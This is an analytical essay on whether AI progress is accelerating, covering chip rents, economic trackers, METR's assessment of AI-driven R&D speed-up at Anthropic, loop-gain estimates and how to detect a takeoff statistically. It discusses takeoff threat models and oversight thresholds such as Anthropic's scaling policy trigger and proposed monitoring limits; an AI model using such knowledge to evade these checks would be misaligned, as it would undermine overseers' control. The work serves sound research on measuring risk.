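Todd argues that if a chip can do the work of a skilled employee, companies should bid up its rent until it approaches the value of that work. An Nvidia H100 rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026, and Todd estimates that it could run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. An American office worker costs around $50 an hour. If AI workers became as useful as human ones and chips remained scarce, rents could rise a lot.

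Chip rents normally fall by about 30% a year as better chips come out, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. On the old trend they would have fallen by 11%, so they were about 46% above the trend. This was the first sharp increase, but rents were still far below wages. Even if they kept rising by 30% every four months, they would take about four years to reach $50 an hour.

A rise in chip rents shows that demand has grown faster than supply, which could happen for several reasons. AI labour may have become more valuable, as Todd suggests. Companies may also be renting chips with investors' money to train models that have yet to earn anything. Ehsan notes that Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and get some of the money back when it buys their cloud services, so it is hard to know how much of the demand would exist without their investment. *Artificial Intelligence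 and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds that prices have climbed for data-centre components such as memory chips, which would raise rents even if an hour of AI work were worth no more than before.

Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term computing power than for capacity it has secured for several years. This is slight evidence for a temporary shortage, because if chip owners expected rents to keep climbing towards human wages, they should be reluctant to commit for years at a discount. But some of the long contracts may date from before rents rose, in which case we can infer little from the price difference about what owners expect now.

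*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats a falling price of AI capital services, adjusted for quality, as an early indicator of wider AI use. This is compatible with Todd's argument because Todd's price is for an hour of chip time and the paper's is for what the chip produces. If chip rents rise by 30% while better algorithms get ten times as much work out of each hour, the cost of the work falls by 87%.

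### Why estimates of AI production look so steady

Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of American AI production is the broadest attempt to combine these quantities. They start from data centres' electricity use, convert it into hours of chip time, and multiply by rental prices to get spending. They then adjust for quality. They divide spending on running models by a price index that falls 94% a year, which is the 97% fall in token prices adjusted for longer answers. They adjust spending on training using an estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

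| | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Use of models, adjusted for quality | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Training, adjusted for quality | 782% | 788% |
| Total AI production, adjusted for quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |

These rates are very high and almost constant, but the method could hardly have given any other result. The improvement factor, which is the growth in the use of models divided by the growth in spending, is 15.9 in both years because Korinek and McKelvey apply one long-run rate of quality improvement throughout. If algorithms had started to improve faster in 2025, as they might in a feedback loop, the estimate would not have changed. Korinek and McKelvey also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, so a rise like the one Todd describes would not appear in their spending figures.

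Growth in computing power, the part of the estimate that could have shown acceleration, barely changed. In the alternative calculation, which uses worldwide chip sales, spending growth slowed from 291% in 2024 to 166% in 2025.

### From Nordhaus's tests to the Takeoff Tracker

For the economy as a whole, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in a 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Nordhaus meant a point after which improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy and growth rises rapidly. There were six signs to look for:

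1. Capital can easily replace labour.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. The amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
5. Information technology's share of capital is rising.
6. Productivity growth that official statistics miss is rising.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates his analysis every month for the United States. It launched as the Takeoff Tracker and is now called the Transformation Tracker. It keeps the second, third and fifth tests. The lab dropped the first and sixth because they are hard to measure regularly, and the fourth because it is unclear which way the ratio of capital to output should move. Companies might build data centres long before they produce much, which would raise the ratio, but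 in a fully automated economy each unit of capital should produce more and more, which would lower it.

The lab added measures of output growth, interest rates and energy, to make twelve indicators in all. It grades each one by comparing recent values with a simulation:

1. It fits a straight trend to the indicator's history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows departures from the trend to persist for a while.
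2. It generates many artificial histories from this fit and refits the trend to each, to account for uncertainty about the trend itself.
3. It simulates values after 2019 as though the trend had gone flat in 2010.
4. It checks where the indicator's latest one-year average falls among the simulated ones.

An average at or above the 95th percentile is "strong" evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is "mild". At or below the 20th percentile the evidence is "contradictory", and anything else is "neutral". The update of 1 July 2026 gave these grades:

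| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and related equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |
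| Contradictory | None |

The only change from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's original version is that the rating for real interest rates moved from neutral to mild. The lab found no decisive evidence in either version.

Both strong grades went to series that are only continuing old trends. In its notes, the lab describes each as continuing its "historical upward trend without signs of abatement". This follows from the third step. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.02 a year since 1997, with random variation of 0.1 around the trend. Compared with a line that went flat in 2010, it would cross the 95th percentile after about eight years, in 2018. It would then qualify as strong evidence every year from the start of the comparison, well before ChatGPT, with no change in its slope.

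The lab chose this deliberately, because it wants a persistent trend to count as evidence and wants an indicator that had been falling to recover lost ground before it gets a good grade. This makes some sense, since capital's share of income would have to keep rising towards 100% in the kind of automated economy the lab is looking for. But the continuation of an old trend doesn't show that AI has sped anything up. The indicators that are already growth rates are more useful for detecting acceleration, because a higher growth rate is itself an acceleration. Four of these five indicators are neutral, and the fifth, electricity generation, shows only a slight uptick.

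### Has productivity growth risen because of AI?

US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, and economists disagree about the cause. Imas changed position in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official data, and now sees signs of gains from AI. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that the information sector's productivity growth since the arrival of generative AI has been well above both its own past rate and the rate for the economy as a whole.

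Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, think the pickup in productivity mostly predates generative AI. They find that most firms still use generative AI lightly or not at all. Bontadini and colleagues also date an acceleration in productivity to after 2017, and attribute much of it to software. The Nightly adds that tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment have both removed workers from less productive jobs, which raises the average productivity of those who remain.

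The timing supports Carollo and colleagues on the economy as a whole. An effect limited to the information sector is more plausible, because people use AI most there, but we should also expect such an effect from ordinary software improvements.

### Why output could lag behind a fast takeoff

Steady output growth is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff in AI ability. Companies have to reorganise before they can get much out of a new technology, which Bontadini and colleagues describe as investment in organisational capital, such as redesigned processes and retrained staff. A better model may be available to everyone on release, but a hospital or an insurer could take years to reorganise around it. AI may also get much better at tasks that were never holding production back. If a company's lawyers need a month to approve each product, designing the product in a day instead of a week hardly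 increases output.

Falling prices also hide growth. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the value added by the American AI sector rose from $102 billion in 2024 to $251 billion in 2025. The increase is about 0.5% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion, even though the sector's quality-adjusted output grew more than twentyfold. They compare this with semiconductors, which improved greatly for decades while their share of the economy stayed small, because each generation was much cheaper for the same performance. If all the quality gains had passed directly into final goods, they would have added at most four percentage points to growth in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey expect the pattern to change if AI starts to replace human labour broadly, since its price would then be compared with wages instead of with the price of last year's models.

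The tracker also responds slowly because it uses one-year averages. If growth rose six months ago, the latest reading would show only half of the rise. A year-long takeoff could be over before the output and productivity indicators changed grade.

Interest rates could rise before any extra output appears, because people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so lenders should demand higher rates. Real interest rates moved up a grade in July, but the lab describes them as "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". They can also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

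## What does evidence from inside AI companies add?

Records from inside an AI company can reveal more about causes than revenue or output can. They cover staff, computing power, unreleased models, and how researchers use AI. If a company's models start improving faster while its training compute grows at the old rate, compute growth can't explain the change. If researchers can name experiments they now run but used to skip, an analyst has direct evidence of one link in the feedback loop.

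Anthropic has begun to publish some of this data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But Anthropic selects and compiles these figures itself. The most detailed outside study so far is by METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026.

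### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

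*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models itself. METR also had the date each model became available to most employees. These dates help in judging causes, because a model can speed up research from the day staff start using it. An analyst with only the public release date could think the speedup began before the model was available.

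METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion on it.

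### How much faster are Anthropic's models improving?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it uses the same kind of statistical model to combine internal and external benchmarks. These are the results that Bot Mutiny reports:

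| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |

The interval of 1.5× to 2.8× understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, and that the wider range comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty. As with the ECI, changing the scale in this way can create or remove an acceleration. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't use the data to choose between them.

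METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including the other companies' models could distort the comparison.

An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year, so the 1.9× speed-up implies about 15 points a year before then. If Anthropic's typical pace was 18 points a year, the speed-up would be 1.6×.

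Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, it said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2×, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97× from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

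### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR reached its answer partly by elimination. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Growth in training compute kept making AI models more capable, but the rate of growth didn't change, so it can't explain why progress got faster. The remaining explanations include hiring, better methods that humans found without AI, and help from AI.

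METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. It guesses that AI's share was about 80%. If the overall pace has doubled, an 80% share means progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

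Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay points out that a third preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

The 80% is therefore an informed judgement that outsiders can't check. METR's staff saw much more evidence than anyone else outside the company, but they say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if training compute is ruled out, faster growth in the computing power used for experiments could still speed up research without any help from AI.

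METR mostly describes AI that helps human researchers. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff saw early signs that it might soon.

### A one-time jump or a lasting change?

A single unusually good model can make a trend look steeper. Suppose a company's models improve steadily by 15 points a year, apart from a one-time gain of seven points halfway through the year. If the models are spread evenly over the year, a straight line fitted to their scores has a slope of about 25 points a year, or 1.7 times the true rate.

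The Mythos models might have caused a jump of this kind. They are larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and the first, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than the models before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern because they continue to improve quickly after the jump. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

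A jump could still account for part of the increase. dprkay refitted METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised this to 1.69 times. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. If so, the average speed-up was smaller than METR's estimate, but progress was still accelerating. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

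nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun that year, offers a different explanation. When the best ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024, the speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company's progress then roughly doubled in pace once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's couldn't also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, adopted later.

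This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. One difficulty is that Anthropic released a model with extended reasoning in February 2025, about eight months before its progress sped up. The company may not have expanded reinforcement learning enough to change the trend until later. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now level off, as OpenAI's did after its speed-up. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps getting stronger, the pace should continue to rise.

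Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. Companies train for the abilities that benchmarks measure, and researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. A constant amount of tuning would raise scores without making the trend steeper, so tuning can explain the speed-up only if Anthropic started doing more of it or got better at it. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so fewer tasks distinguish the newest models.

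### Why do staff report much larger gains?

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a 12-fold speed-up for individuals would not make the company's models improve 12 times as fast.

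Part of the reason is that AI doesn't speed up every task equally. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and doesn't affect the other half, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

People also change what they do when a task becomes quicker. An engineer who used to make one chart by hand may now make twelve in the same time, but the extra eleven might add little to the research. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (how much the work is worth to the person, team or leadership). Measures of speed can overstate the gain because people do more of the tasks that AI does well, including some that were not worth doing before.

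Lines of code have the same problem. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note listed by METR, nevertheless infers a substantial gain from the figure. In a simple model where code and other work matter equally, a researcher who produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If half of that code were padding, useful code would have increased fourfold and the researcher would be √4, or two, times as productive.

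The results of staff surveys also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of the fourfold productivity gain that staff had estimated earlier. AI would have to be as useful as letting each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely. Staff may have meant something much weaker by their estimate.

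### How Cotra gets from 2× to a possible takeoff

Cotra approaches the question from the other direction and calculates how much AI must have sped up researchers for overall progress to double. The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If *c* is the growth rate of training compute and *m* is the growth rate of efficiency, both measured on a logarithmic scale, overall progress is *c* + *m*. For progress to double while *c* stays the same, efficiency has to grow at a new rate *m*′:

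*c* + *m*′ = 2(*c* + *m*), so *m*′/*m* = 2 + *c*/*m*

Efficiency must now improve 2.5 times as fast if it used to contribute twice as much as compute, or three times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2–3× to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour when the computing power for experiments is fixed. Multiplying research output by 2–3 then takes 4–9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that researchers would need a tenfold speed-up.

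The result is close to the 12× from the Slack polls, but the polls are too unreliable to confirm it. The result also depends heavily on METR's estimate. Before the adjustment for harder ideas, an overall speed-up of 1.4× would imply that researchers work about 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast, and a speed-up of 3× would imply 16 to 25 times as fast.

The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year also assumes that this speed-up compounds. The doubling so far does not establish how strongly it will. Three invented cases start at twice the old pace and show how long it would take to make as much progress as ten years at the old pace:

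| What happens to the pace | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It stays at 2× | 5 years |
| It doubles after progress worth 2, then another 4, then another 8 old-pace years | 2.5 years |
| It doubles after every 2 old-pace years of progress | 1.9 years |

In the last case, the first two years' worth of progress takes 12 months, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. The total time never exceeds two years, however much progress is made. In the middle case, each doubling of the pace takes 12 months, so progress keeps accelerating but remains finite at every date. One year of data at about twice the old pace is compatible with all three cases.

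A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the compounding. In Cotra's square-root formula, extra labour keeps increasing research output, though with diminishing returns. If labour were a poorer substitute for experiments, as in the earlier example where research output could at most double, AI's contribution might already be near its maximum.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant because METR saw internal forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The cost of AI assistance could also become a limit. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that researchers at the 90th percentile of usage used about $7,500 of tokens a day in August, double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI only a tenth of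 that, dprkay thinks spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable.

### Pretraining loss as a separate check

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining loss over time, which avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. Loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Companies often convert it to perplexity:

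perplexity = exp(loss)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reducing the loss from 2.08 to 1.79 lowers the perplexity to 6.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss curve going back to GPT-3.5 in November, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December. Loss falls over time on both charts, which would happen whether progress was steady or accelerating. Loss can't fall to zero because some text is impossible to predict, and equal reductions may get harder as loss approaches its minimum.

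Comparing loss with the AECI could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If reinforcement learning caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, the AECI should have accelerated without a matching change in loss. If AI is speeding up research across the company, pretraining should improve faster too. However, dprkay guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later stages, so the change might take a while to appear. A faster fall in loss wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause, since more training compute and better human ideas also reduce loss.

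### Is the loop still below the threshold?

METR's estimate is compatible with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which put the gain of the research loop at 0.56, because a loop with a gain below one can still double the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more outside inputs, while METR measured how much faster it had become as those inputs grew.

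The earlier formula for steady growth allows a rough comparison. If *g*₀ is the pace without help from AI and *g* is the actual pace, the gain is

*r* = 1 − *g*₀/*g*

METR's central estimates are a pace of 2 and an AI share of 80%, so *g*₀ is 1.2 and the gain is 0.40. Other plausible values also give a gain below one:

| Pace compared with before | Share of the increase due to AI | Pace without AI | Loop gain |
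|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 80% | 1.06× | 0.18 |
| 2× | 80% | 1.2× | 0.40 |
| 2× | 100% | 1× | 0.50 |
| 3× | 80% | 1.4× | 0.53 |

These calculations assume that growth has settled at its new rate. If the loop has only recently become stronger, progress may still be speeding up, and the formula will understate the gain. With a gain above one, progress would pass twice the old pace and keep accelerating, so METR's result can't rule out a gain that high. The calculations also assume that AI did not contribute to the earlier pace. If it did, the true gain is higher.

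The staff surveys provide another rough check. The calibration used the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By October, staff were reporting a 12-fold gain, three times as much. At 29 points a year, ability would have risen by about 14.5 points in those six months. If an AECI point is about the same size as an ECI point, the gain is

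(ln 3 / 14.5) × 6.5 = 0.49

If staff exaggerated by the same factor in both surveys, this result would not change. But the surveys asked different questions, so the threefold increase may be wrong. For the gain to reach one, the same increase would have had to come with only about seven points of improvement, or three months of progress at the current pace.

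## What would count as a signal of acceleration?

Evidence about takeoff speed is useful only if it is more likely to appear before a fast takeoff than before a slow one, or the reverse. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if takeoff will be fast / probability if it will be slow)

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

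| Evidence | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators rise together | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 20.5% |
| Ability speeds up by more than its inputs explain | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |

The joint rise hardly changes the estimate because AI companies would probably be growing in either case. Adding more rising series doesn't help much, since even four independent ones with a ratio of 1.03 each would have a combined ratio of only 1.13, and AI indicators aren't independent. A failure to rise together would have been more informative. The ratio would then have been 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, which would have lowered the estimate from 20% to 9%.

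The ratio of 10 assumes that we know whether a speed-up happened. In practice we have a statistical test, which can miss a real speed-up or report one that isn't there. If the test detects 80% of real speed-ups and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the probability of a positive result is

fast takeoff: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

slow takeoff: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875

and the ratio falls to 4.9. If false alarms happen 20% of the time, it falls to 2.2. So a good signal of acceleration has to be hard to produce by accident.

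### Six tests for a speed-up

An indicator signals acceleration only if its growth rate rises, not just its level. Rescaling the ECI can change the shape of its trend, so it is also worth checking a measure that rescaling doesn't affect, such as how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score is falling.

Separately built measures should show the same acceleration. If two measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and their errors are unrelated, both will give one only 0.25% of the time. If they share a fault, the chance could still be 5%. So it matters that Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, though this doesn't rule out an acceleration, because a real one could be limited to coding and mathematics.

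The speed-up should also be larger than growth in computing power and staff can explain. Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 ECI points per log unit of training compute gives a rough estimate of how much improvement to subtract for training compute. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year while its training compute grows 5× a year. To raise that pace by 30% through training compute alone, the company would need to grow its training compute about 10× a year, which it might manage for a while. To double the pace, it would need about 50× a year. A doubling is therefore much harder to attribute to training compute, although an analyst would still have to rule out hiring and extra computing power for experiments.

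If AI is causing research to speed up, the speed-up should appear first where AI does most of the work. Suppose teams that delegate most of their work to AI go from 10 useful experiments a month to 18, while teams that delegate little go from 10 to 12. More funding or better chips would probably have helped both groups, so the extra factor of 1.5 (1.8 divided by 1.2) is a rough estimate of AI's effect. The estimate would be too high if managers gave AI the projects that were easiest to speed up.

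To count as a signal of acceleration, a faster pace should last for several releases and preferably appear at several companies. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's jump in ability may reflect a temporary speedup if it came from an unusually large training run. Progress would then slow again as training compute returned to its trend. Evidence from other companies helps to rule out a change that only affects one company's benchmarks, but it isn't essential, because a company with much better internal models could accelerate alone.

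Finally, the analyst has to fix the rule before seeing the data, because small choices can change the result. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, moving the breakpoint by one release changes Anthropic's measured speed-up from 1.86× to 4.28×. The rule should specify the measure, the baseline period, the models that count and how often to apply it. The frequency matters because testing five companies every quarter, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, would produce about one false alarm a year.

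Forecasts can serve the same purpose. Redwood Research's essay on the fourfold productivity claim said in advance that a real gain of that size would radically shorten its author's timelines. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. Because METR's estimate of about 2× contradicted a forecast like that, it is more informative than it would be if everyone had explained afterwards why they expected it.

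### How long would detection take?

Suppose a company's models have been improving by 15 ECI points a year, and then the pace changes. Over the next year the company releases six models at even intervals, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. That is reasonable for a recent model, since Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Some models have wider intervals, such as 124.3 to 136.9 for the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

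The standard error of a fitted slope is the noise divided by the spread of the release dates:

standard error = 2 / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

With releases at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 year, the squared deviations of the release dates from their mean sum to 0.70, and the standard error is 2.4 points a year. Doubling the pace would add 15 points a year, or more than six standard errors. A 30% rise would add 4.5 points a year, or 1.9 standard errors, so it would have slightly less than an even chance of passing the usual threshold of two.

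The last column below gives the time needed for an 80% chance of passing that threshold, assuming releases continue at the same intervals. An 80% chance requires a true rise of about 2.8 standard errors.

| Rise in pace | Standard errors after one year | Releases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 11 | 24 months |
| 30% | 1.9 | 8 | 17 months |
| 50% | 3.1 | 6 | 12 months |
| 100% | 6.3 | 4 | 7 months |

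These times assume that we know the old pace exactly. If we also estimated the old pace from six releases over a year, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points per year. A doubling would still be clear, but a 30% rise would be only 1.3 standard errors. But the best reasoning models have on average stayed within about one point of their ECI trend, so 2 points of noise may be too high an estimate for frontier models.

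Correlated errors can make the estimate less certain than it looks. For example, two models that share a base model may both do unusually well on the same benchmarks. If the six releases were three such pairs, and both models in each pair had the same error, the standard error would rise from 2.4 to 3.2.

An error that grows over time is worse. If a company tuned its models to benchmarks a little more with each release, and this added 4.5 points over the year, the result would look exactly like a 30% speed-up. Testing more of the company's models wouldn't help, because they would all have the same problem.

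Unreleased models shorten the wait because they provide more readings and arrive sooner than public ones. One unreleased model between each pair of releases would make 11 readings in the year and reduce the standard error to 1.9, small enough for a 30% rise to exceed two standard errors.

Public release dates can hide an acceleration if companies start holding models back for longer. Suppose a company's pace rises from 15 to 19.5 points a year, but its delay before release grows from two months to four during the first year at the new pace. Twelve months of progress then appears over 14 months, so the public trend is only 16.7 points a year and more than half of the speed-up is hidden.

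### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic already has a threshold for accelerating progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks as its models improve. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
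- The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

The threshold does well on several of the six tests. It concerns a growth rate, it excludes ordinary inputs, and it uses the fastest earlier rate for comparison, so a slow year in the baseline can't create a false speed-up. "Plausibly attributable" is a low bar for showing the cause, which suits an early warning but not a conclusion about takeoff. Cotra also describes the two conditions without naming a measure of capability, and the choice of measure can matter more than the data. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analysed the same index.

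It is also hard to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold when it is close to it. METR's interval of 1.5× to 2.8× leaves roughly even odds that the true pace is above 2×. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its private August estimate of just below 2× was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2×. Readers would have learned much more from an estimate with its range than from the public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research.

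Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic lowered its confidence in the August judgement because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

A company could set a limit on the level of ability instead of its growth rate. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. A company can check a level with one model, but needs several to measure a growth rate. However, a limit based on pretraining loss alone would miss an acceleration that came from reinforcement learning.

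### What companies publish and what they could add

Two of Anthropic's three published measurements are relevant to acceleration. The amount of research done by AI helps show where a speed-up should appear first, and the division of computing power helps rule out an increase in experiments as the cause. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That would make it useful to the outside evaluators who Anthropic plans to let check the figures.

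However, we can't infer the speed of research from the share of it that AI leads. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's part takes time too. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Even if that is right, we would need to know the return to research to say how fast progress would then be.

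Shares also can't exceed 100%. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That share can rise by less than 20 percentage points, however much more useful Claude becomes.

OpenAI has published similar data, including how quickly its researchers run experiments and how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed a level at which these measurements would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is separate from these measurements.

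Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three things that would help to estimate the strength of the research loop directly:

- **The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.** Published estimates differ enough to move the calculated loop gain from below one to above it.
- **How research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI models.** The smaller the share that goes to people, the less a gain in their productivity adds to research effort.
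- **How much AI contributes to research,** for example the share of technical advances that AI produces. This could replace surveys in which staff guess at their own productivity.

None of these would require a company to reveal how its algorithms work, but a competitor might still learn something from the growth rate of efficiency, which is one of the things Anthropic had METR redact.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics and argues that no single one is enough. It rates researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power and the capital share of research spending as fairly easy for companies to track. Headcount and computing power help test whether inputs explain a speed-up. The capital share is harder to interpret. A company that spends $2 billion on staff and $8 billion on computing has a capital share of 80%. If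 it doubles its computing budget, the share rises to 89%, even if AI does no more of the research.

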